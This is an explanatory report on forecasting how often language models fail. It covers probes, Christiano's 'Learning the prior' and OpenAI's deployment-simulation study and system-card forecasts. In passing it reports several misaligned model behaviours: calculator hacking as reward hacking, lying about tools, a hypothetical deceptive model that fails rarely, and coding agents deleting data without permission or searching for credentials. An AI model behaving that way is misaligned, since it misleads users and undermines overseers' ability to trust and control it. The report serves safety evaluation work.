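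Past scores may not predict results on a new task, though. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, and that familiarity with a subject didn't explain the variation. The models' probabilities for individual cases were usually poorly calibrated, so events given a 70% chance might happen much more or less often than that. But in many tasks, the models were more accurate when their probabilities were closer to 0% or 100%. A firm could use this to decide which answers to check, although it would have to run the model on every input to get the probabilities.

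Using the model's internal activations may give better predictions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read these activations after the model has processed the question but before it writes anything. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

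For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.84 at temperature zero, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the words of the question. But on programming tasks with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based classifier scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. A firm that rents its model and can't see the activations might therefore predict results about as well without them on some tasks.

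The probes did worse as models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of this loss, reaching 0.76. Predicting the probability of success on each problem, which corresponds to 1 − p_i, was harder. On a set of competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and measured probabilities fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort rose, and the complex probe did worse than the simple one. These results suggest that probes may struggle to predict the behaviour of current models, which often reason at length before answering.

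A fairly high AUROC can also be inadequate when faults are rare. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.8 on the backlog, and the scores for good and faulty answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the firm runs the 500 most suspicious letters, it will find about 61 of the 200 faults, compared with 10 in a random 500. The predictor is therefore useful for choosing which letters to run first. But to find 180 of the faults, the firm would have to run about 5,400 letters, more than half the list.

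Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, 2025) avoid some of this difficulty by predicting quality scores from the input and the model's output together. They tested this on 11 datasets and tasks with long answers, and report useful predictions from as few as 16 training examples. They also ask for an interval around each predicted score, so a firm could send the most uncertain answers to staff. Predicting scores this way replaces most of the grading, but the firm still has to run the model on every letter.

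### Learning the prior

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) considers a related problem in which nobody can look up the right answers. D is a set of past questions with known answers, and D* is a set of new questions, such as forecasts needed for planning. The usual method is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D*. Christiano worries that the network's answers to the new questions depend on details of the training method and may differ from what a sensible person would conclude from the same evidence.

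If D is small, he suggests having people study it, forecast the answers to randomly selected questions from D*, and train a network to predict those forecasts. The network then answers the rest of D*. People apply past lessons to new questions, and the network only has to imitate them on questions from the same set.

If D is too large for anyone to study, a short text Z takes its place. Z might contain background facts, rules of thumb and rough estimates. A person judges how plausible Z is, and also says what answer they would expect to a question if Z were true. A network f learns to imitate the second kind of judgement, and the procedure searches for the Z that maximises

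log Prior(Z) + sum over D of log f(y | x, Z)

The first term favours assumptions a person finds plausible, and the second favours assumptions that explain the past answers. For the firm's letters, D could be last year's graded answers, D* this year's letters, and Z a page of notes such as "the model confuses the two addresses when a customer has moved". A reviewer can judge whether such a note is believable and what it implies for a particular letter without reading last year's archive.

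Christiano wants Z to grow to the size of a library, with other AI systems helping people use it. Finding a good Z could be very hard, and he says the proposal might fail for philosophical or technical reasons. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a later explanation of the idea, calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

Even without the ambitious parts, someone who knows the questions can choose some at random, get trusted answers to them, and use the network's errors on those to estimate its error rate on the rest. The training data need not resemble D*, because only the split between checked and unchecked questions has to be random. A firm could train an outcome predictor on last year's letters or write one by hand from an engineer's hunches. The 4.1-point margin applies as long as the firm finishes the predictor before checking it on 1,000 random letters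 from this year's list.

The system must not be able to tell which answers will be checked, since it could then be accurate only on those. The firm can prevent this by recording all the answers, or all the predictor's guesses, before it draws the sample. The checks also depend on what the answers are compared with. In Christiano's scheme, this is a person's forecasts given Z, so random checks can show that the network imitates the person well, but not that the forecasts will come true. An evaluator who can run the tested model on the selected letters has a much better standard, the model's actual outputs.

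### Averages and disasters

In the comments on *Learning the prior*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a good average doesn't rule out a disastrous answer. Suppose people check N of a model's answers during training, and the model then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The model has no way to distinguish training from use, but it could still give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time.

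With N = 1,000, this is a chance of 1 in 10,000 per answer. The model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answer in the 1,000 checks, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000 answers. The statistical limits are still correct, but after 1,000 clean checks the rule of three allows up to 30 failures in 10,000 answers, and even one may cause a catastrophe.

Christiano agreed that his approach limits only average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need a separate solution, such as adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. But he argued that such a search is useful only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which his proposal is meant to help them do. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, sided with Kokotajlo. Hubinger thought that training on random samples of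 the real questions helps a lot, but that with limited data it could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some percentage of the time.

Christiano's reply seems right about the order of work, since a firm can't search for disasters it wouldn't recognise. But he concedes the main point, and searching for bad inputs wouldn't solve Kokotajlo's example. There the catastrophic answer depends on chance rather than on the question, so no letter is more likely than another to produce it. An outcome predictor would have no differences between letters to learn from, and running the backlog once as a test wouldn't show what a second run will produce.

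For a fixed backlog, the firm can hold back the answers and check all of them for disasters before sending any. This is easier than full grading if the firm can say what would count as a disaster. For example, a simple program could read all 10,000 answers and stop any that promise a customer more than £1,000. If the model will also answer future letters, the firm has to keep the program running as long as it uses the model, and the program will stop only the disasters that somebody thought of in advance.

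## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

Deployment simulation runs an unreleased chatbot model on recorded conversation prefixes in place of messages that users haven't written yet.

Advertisers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. To estimate how a new rule for choosing advertisements would have performed last month, a website can take its log of visits, keep everything about each visit fixed and change only the rule. This is called *offline replay*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) cites work on advertising by Bottou and colleagues from 2013 as a precedent for treating a change to a running system this way.

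An advertising log shows whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement she saw, but not whether she would have clicked on another one. Replaying a conversation avoids this problem for one reply, because the new model can write the reply and a grader can read it. Nobody knows what the user would have written back, so deployment simulation stops there. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

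OpenAI had tried the idea in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the earlier work could predict whether a behaviour would become far more common. The December work also reported two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Williams and colleagues reused its categories of misaligned behaviour with slight refinements.

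### The method step by step

1. **Sample prefixes.** The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the prefix and discards the rest of the conversation.
2. **Generate replies.** The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated process searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
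4. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** The developer adds any important new kinds to its categories, fixes a grader prompt for each category, and counts. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the same graders read the new model's real conversations. The developer then asks whether its categories missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

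Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X shows a behaviour on prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) for X's production rate. The method uses r(X → Y), a list rate, to forecast r(X).

A prefix usually contains replies by the old model. If a customer wrote to the firm, got an answer and wrote back, the new model has to continue from the old model's answer. After release, it will continue from its own answers, which may be better or worse.

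The check in step 5 uses the same grader for the forecast and the production rate, so close agreement shows only that the developer can predict the grader's verdicts. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies, both rates will include about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, which will make them look closer than the true rates are.

### Which conversations OpenAI replayed

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour before seeing the results, and made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

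They used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They also excluded:

- temporary chats
- OpenAI employees' conversations
- business customers' traffic through ChatGPT Enterprise
- traffic from software that other companies build on the models
- traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files

These conversations had no chance of being selected, so the forecasts don't cover them, just as the firm's estimate didn't cover the letters in a language its staff couldn't read.

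The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were misalignment categories, including ways of deceiving the user, such as inventing the results of a tool, and cases where the model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. For the misalignment categories, it also read the model's reasoning.

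### The preregistered test

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour better than simply assuming that it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. They preregistered the test, publicly recording their forecasts and method of comparison before seeing the outcomes. They filed the first version of the preregistration on March 6, 2026, six days before the two-week measurement period began.

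They scored both forecasts by *negative log-likelihood*, a penalty that is smaller when a forecast makes the observed count more probable. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the penalty per reply is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

For a rare behaviour with a measured rate of q, the penalty for forecasting a rate of p exceeds the lowest possible penalty by about q log(q/p) + p − q. Forecasting half the measured rate adds about 0.19q to the penalty, so the same twofold miss adds 100 times as much for a behaviour seen in 300 replies per 100,000 as for one seen in 3 per 100,000.

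The researchers then averaged the difference between the two penalties over the 20 categories. If neither forecast were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. So they calculated the average for all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of assigning plus or minus signs to the 20 differences. The p-value is the share of these averages that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

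| Version of the forecasts | Categories where the simulation did better | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The April version came after GPT-5.4's release, but the researchers say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. That makes it a fair test of forecasting skill, though only the March version existed early enough to inform the release.

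They made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the rival look much worse than it was. Correcting the figure turned the simulation's small average advantage into a small disadvantage. They also fixed a mistake that had weakened a second rival, based on deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation still beat that rival (p = 0.047), but they no longer call the result confirmatory.

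The test therefore showed no overall advantage for the simulation over assuming that nothing would change. It can't establish that the two are equally good, though, because a few common behaviours largely determined the result. The table gives some of the published rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
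| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but its poor prediction for fabricated facts roughly cancelled that gain. It would have been ahead on average if fabricated facts had been excluded, and would have done much worse if lying about tools had been excluded.

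### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, so anyone who knows which ones can get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5x for both. A logarithmic correlation also ignores any constant factor, so forecasts that were all ten times too low could still have a perfect correlation.

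The simulation looks better where behaviour changed. Williams and colleagues point out that it had a lower error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5x between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It did so in only three of the other nine. The larger changes matter most for a release, and a forecast of no change can never predict them.

But limiting the comparison to categories with large changes automatically favours the simulation, because the error of the "no change" forecast is the size of the change. A developer also can't make this selection before release, when it knows only which changes the simulation predicts. Going by the published rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rates by 1.5x or more in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated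 facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose.

Part of the problem was a constant bias in the simulation. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.2 and got a harassment rate of 37.6, although its measured rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 therefore didn't really indicate a large fall, because the simulation gave nearly the same result for both models.

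Williams and colleagues predict the direction of a change by comparing two simulations, so that any bias common to both cancels out. For changes of at least 1.5x, this gave the right direction 84% of the time across all categories. For disallowed content alone, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), and in 20 of 27 when smaller changes were included. The one miss among those 13 was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the measured rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* (2026) reported the 92%, but not the failure to beat the previous model's rates overall.

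A developer could also use the pair of simulations to correct the forecast, by multiplying the old model's measured rate by the simulated change. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the measured 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine content categories with published figures, the correction would have made the forecast worse about as often as better. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have changed the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the measured rate was 11.4.

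### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, OpenAI's term for a model using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, a user who asks for a current price might get an answer that appears to come from a search when the model has only done a sum. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was more frequent than any other misaligned behaviour the study measured in any of the four models.

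Williams and colleagues argue that deployment simulation would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. They replayed conversations between users and GPT-5, which didn't behave this way. Nothing in the users' messages hinted at it either, but it appeared in GPT-5.1's replies to them. Graders for known kinds of misbehaviour could have missed it. The automated audit wasn't limited to known kinds, and it flagged the behaviour as new.

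This illustrates why the method includes an audit as well as graders. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, which seems right, because finding one common behaviour doesn't show that the audit would notice a rare one. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the simulation hadn't missed any new kind that was common enough for the audit to detect.

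The simulation badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 replies per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7. The measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation had predicted that the problem would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

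### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model or because the test conditions differ from real use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Because the prefixes came from GPT-5.4's own deployment, any systematic difference between the simulated and production rates had to come from the test environment.

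With the notation from earlier, the full error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same test environment on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the error from using the old model's conversations. The second compares the simulation with real use on the same model's conversations, so it measures the error from the test environment.

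The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the behaviour's rate per 100,000 is 10 in production, 20 when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own conversations, and 12 in the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment doubles the rate and the old prefixes multiply it by 0.6, so the forecast is only 1.2 times the production rate. A developer who saw only the final figure would think the simulation was realistic, and might get a much worse forecast next time.

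In the GPT-5.4 study, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5x, so the environment alone made the simulated rate of calculator hacking at least eight times too low (21/2.5 = 8.4).

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. The difference in software plausibly explains the miss on calculator hacking, because that behaviour depends on how the model uses its browser tool. Realistic tools are harder to provide when their results depend on files or websites that change.

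The environment was a better main problem for OpenAI to have than the prefixes, because a developer can improve its own test software but can't get next month's user messages in advance. It can also check the environment before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. However, this check may miss a fault that affects only the new model, such as one in a tool that the old model didn't use.

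The error from prefixes may also be larger at other releases. The four models came out within about seven months and did similar things for their users, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Using older conversations may have made even GPT-5.4 harder to forecast than necessary. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, about five weeks before GPT-5.4's release, and the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation, but the researchers now think the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

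When the list is the deployment, as with a company's nightly prompts, the error from prefixes disappears and only the environment's error remains.

### Forecasts published with new models

OpenAI published forecasts for the 11 content categories in the GPT-5.4 system card in March 2026, describing them as a pilot. For harassment, it forecast about 47 violations per 100,000 replies (99.9534% compliance), and the measured rate was 63.4. The forecasts had a median error of about 1.9x compared with the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured, and 10 of the 11 were too low. Some of this difference may come from changes in measurement, because the card and the later paper also give different rates for GPT-5.2. For sexual content, the card gives that model about 60 violations per 100,000 and the paper gives 88.7.

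OpenAI published estimates of the same kind with GPT-5.5 in April, but nobody knows how accurate they were. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed its simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the old forecasts with GPT-5.5's production rates. If a developer changes its measurements whenever it improves its forecasting method, it never builds up a track record. It could avoid this by running the old graders once on the new conversations before retiring them.

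For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, the July card forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. It gives predicted changes between two simulations, along with absolute rates such as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI highlights four changes as unlikely to be noise:

- sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies
- bad responses to mental-health problems falling from 0.03% to 0.02%
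- concealed uncertainty falling by 10%
- misrepresentation of completed work falling by about 30%

OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the GPT-5.4 study, up to two would be expected to appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed. One or two of the four may therefore be false alarms.

The simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. After the miss with GPT-5.4, this result is reassuring only if the revised simulation reproduces the behaviour in a model known to show it.

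The card also contains the environment check described above. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with that model's production rates. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misaligned behaviour. To judge whether such errors are real, the card calculates how large a ratio could arise from random counts alone. If the graders flag k₁ replies in the simulation and k₂ in production, from samples of equal size, the ratio should stay within a factor of

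exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

about 90% of the time when the true rates are equal. With 10 flagged replies in each sample, this factor is 2.1, so even a twofold difference could be noise. With 100 in each, it is 1.26. By this standard, most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with noise, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. These figures cover only the environment's error for the old model, so the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol could still be further off.

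OpenAI also uses the method to predict how coding agents will behave inside the company, with a second model imitating the tools. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of employees' use then found increases of similar size, which supports the forecast, though the card gives no figures for how closely the forecast and the monitoring agreed.

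The forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again concerns coding inside the company. OpenAI replayed 54,218 recorded tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, Astra's replies received more flags for searching for credentials. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its own staff's use, not as a measure of safety for the public. The card's sections on model safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and no check of July's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

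It is unclear how widely other laboratories use this method. Williams and colleagues write that developers across the industry generally test models before release on a mix of artificial prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts chosen for their difficulty or severity. The results so far come from a single company that chose the categories, built the graders and holds the private conversations. Other developers could test the method independently on their own records, and they would need to publish both their forecasts and the rates they later observed in production.

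## How the choice of inputs biases the estimate

When a list is used to estimate the failure rate on a larger set of inputs, the estimate depends on how people chose the list, and running the model on every input in the list doesn't correct a poor choice. Suppose a chatbot received 10 million messages last month, and its developer kept 100,000 of them as a test list and wants to know the failure rate for all 10 million. If messages that cause failures were more likely to be kept, the failure rate on the list will be too high.

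### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits this error into three factors. Let y_j = 1 if the model fails on message j and 0 if it doesn't, and let R_j = 1 if message j is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The average of R_j over the pool is f, the share of the pool that is on the list. The list rate is then

list rate = (average of R_j × y_j over the pool) / f

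Subtracting the pool rate, which is the average of y_j, gives

list rate − pool rate = (average of R_j × y_j − f × pool rate) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance between being selected and failing. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). So

list rate − pool rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

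where σ is the standard deviation of y, or √(pool rate × (1 − pool rate)). This is plain algebra, so it holds for any list, however people chose it. If the list is the whole deployment, f is 1 and the error is zero. To use the identity for future messages, the developer can treat the list and the future messages as a single pool, so that "being selected" means having arrived early enough to be on the list.

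Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.005. With f = 0.01, the error is

0.005 × √99 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.0995 = 0.00495

The list rate is therefore about 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the true rate. A correlation of only 0.005 produces this difference, because here it means that a message the model fails on had a 1.5% chance of being on the list, compared with 1% for any other message.

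A random sample of m messages has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error of the list gives

m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) = 404

So the 100,000 chosen messages give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The usual formula for a 95% interval, which assumes random selection, gives 1.42% to 1.57%, far from the true rate. An interval from 400 random messages would be much wider, but it would usually contain the true rate. Meng uses the name "Big Data Paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

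Random selection avoids the problem because it keeps the correlation tiny, typically around 1/√N, or 0.0003 for 10 million messages. Adding more messages chosen in the same biased way may not help at all. If failing messages are still 1.5 times as likely to be picked, a list of 200,000 will still have a failure rate of about 1.5%. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of passively collected data, also concludes that adding data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor selection.

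Meng estimated a correlation of this size, about −0.005, between supporting Trump and reporting that choice in a large survey before the 2016 US election. Trump supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million voters, 1% of those eligible, would give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official figures. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents and no random selection, was less accurate than a designed survey with 2,700.

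Nobody can calculate ρ from the list alone, because every message on it was selected. A developer can calculate ρ for an old model by comparing that model's list rate with its production rate, then assume that the new model's correlation will be similar. But the correlation depends on which messages a model fails on, and that can change with a new release.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to work that applied the identity to vaccination surveys, objects that the identity ignores every source of survey error except selection. Applying it to a language model therefore means assuming that the grader's verdicts are correct. The response also argues that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as tracking trends. This matters for model testing because a list that always overstates the rate by a factor of 1.5 would still show correctly whether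 a new model is better than the old one.

### Reweighting for a known change in the mix

If the developer knows how the list differs from the deployment, it can correct for the difference. In the firm's case, complaints (11% faulty) will rise from 1,000 to 3,000 of the 10,000 letters, and simple letters (1% faulty) will make up the rest. The firm can weight each kind's fault rate by its future share:

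0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%

This is the same as counting each complaint on the list 0.3/0.1 = 3 times and each simple letter 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. These weights depend on what the firm knows about the mix of next month's post, whereas the evaluator sets sampling weights in advance. The firm may be able to learn the mix easily, because sorting new letters into two piles doesn't require running the model.

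Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 complaints now represent 3,000. If the letters are random draws within each kind, the 4% forecast has a standard error of about 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for a list of the same size with the right mix. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, these weights multiply the middle factor by about 1.2, so they help only if they reduce the correlation by more than a sixth.

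Reweighting depends on two assumptions:

- Every kind of input in the deployment also appears on the list.
- Failure depends only on the recorded features, so that within each recorded kind, the failure rate is the same on the list as in the deployment.

Suppose the first assumption fails because the firm launches a new product, and 1,000 of next month's letters ask about it. The other 9,000 letters keep the expected mix and contain 360 faults. The new letters could add between 0 and 1,000 more, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%. Weighting can't narrow this range, because the list has no letters about the product. Having a few would help only slightly. If the list had five, each would stand in for 200 of next month's letters, and one more fault among the five would raise the forecast by two percentage points.

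The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 800 of the complaints on the list concern a single charge, with a 5% fault rate, and 200 concern several charges, with a 35% fault rate. That makes 40 + 70 = 110 faults, or 11%. Next month, after a billing error, half of the 3,000 complaints concern several charges. That makes 75 + 525 = 600 faults, and with 70 more from the simple letters, the overall rate is 6.7%. A firm that recorded only "complaint" or "simple" would still forecast 4%. Recording the number of charges would have given the right forecast, but the firm would have needed to know that the number mattered.

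The firm can check the second assumption by running the model on a small random sample of the new letters when they arrive. With a sample of 500 letters, it could usually distinguish a true rate of 6.7% from a forecast of 4%.

The second assumption is least plausible when people choose inputs because a model failed on them. A complaint that an engineer saved after the model answered it badly is probably harder than other complaints in some way that the firm's records may not show.

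### Prompts chosen for past failures

OpenAI has a large set of such lists, called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It reports results on them in its system cards. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with a random sample of ordinary traffic across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, which gave 27 chances to predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

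In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by at least 1.5x, ordinary traffic predicted the right direction in 12, and the prompts chosen for past failures did so in 7. The difference comes from only five cases, three in extremism and two in violent wrongdoing. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the chosen extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, ordinary traffic was right in 9 of 10 cases and the chosen prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, ordinary traffic was right in 8 and the chosen prompts in 9.

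The evidence therefore favours ordinary traffic for large changes, though less strongly than 12 against 7 suggests. The extremism result still shows a weakness of the chosen prompts. Once every model passes them all, they can't show any further change, such as the rise in the rate in actual use from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Ordinary traffic barely detected this rise either. The simulated rate of 1.3 per 100,000 would be only two or three flagged replies in 200,000.

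Predicting the rate itself from these prompts requires a conversion, because models fail on them far more often than in use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21% of its replies to the relevant prompts, about 330 times its production rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues took the failure rate on the prompts, x, and the production rate, q, for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

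log q = α log x + β

They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts into the equation, after adding 0.5 to each failure count and 1 to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The table shows the forecast and measured rates per 100,000 replies for six of the nine categories.

| Behaviour | Failures on chosen prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Forecast from chosen prompts | Forecast from ordinary traffic | Measured |
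|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Each line fits two unknowns to only three points, so it can easily reflect a chance pattern. On the published figures, α is negative for both sexual content and violent wrongdoing, so the fitted lines predict that a model which fails more often on the chosen prompts will fail less often in use. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the chosen prompts, while every earlier model had some. Extending the line beyond the earlier models' range gave a forecast about 16 times too low.

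Ordinary traffic forecast the rate better in 6 of the 9 categories, but the researchers don't call this result confirmatory because it comes from a corrected test that was run too late to count as a prediction. In the test they registered before seeing the outcomes, ordinary traffic forecast better in 8 categories (p = 0.006), but a programming error had weakened the competing forecast. Nearly all of the average advantage comes from three categories: non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism.

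The converted forecasts were poor. According to the published figures, reusing GPT-5.2's production rate as the forecast would have been more accurate in five of the nine categories. With data from only three earlier models, the conversion seems to add little to what the developer already knew.

### WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use public conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 through free chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers publish their conversations.

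The people who accepted this offer may differ from other users. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing or other creative work and only 7% with coding. Automated classifiers flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic, and 89% of the messages flagged by one classifier were labelled sexual. Reweighting might correct the mix of languages or topics, but it can't add kinds of use that didn't exist in 2023.

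Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replacing only the final reply. The mean multiplicative error relative to production rates was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. An outside group could reasonably use WildChat to tell whether a behaviour is common or rare, but not to reliably detect a 1.5x change.

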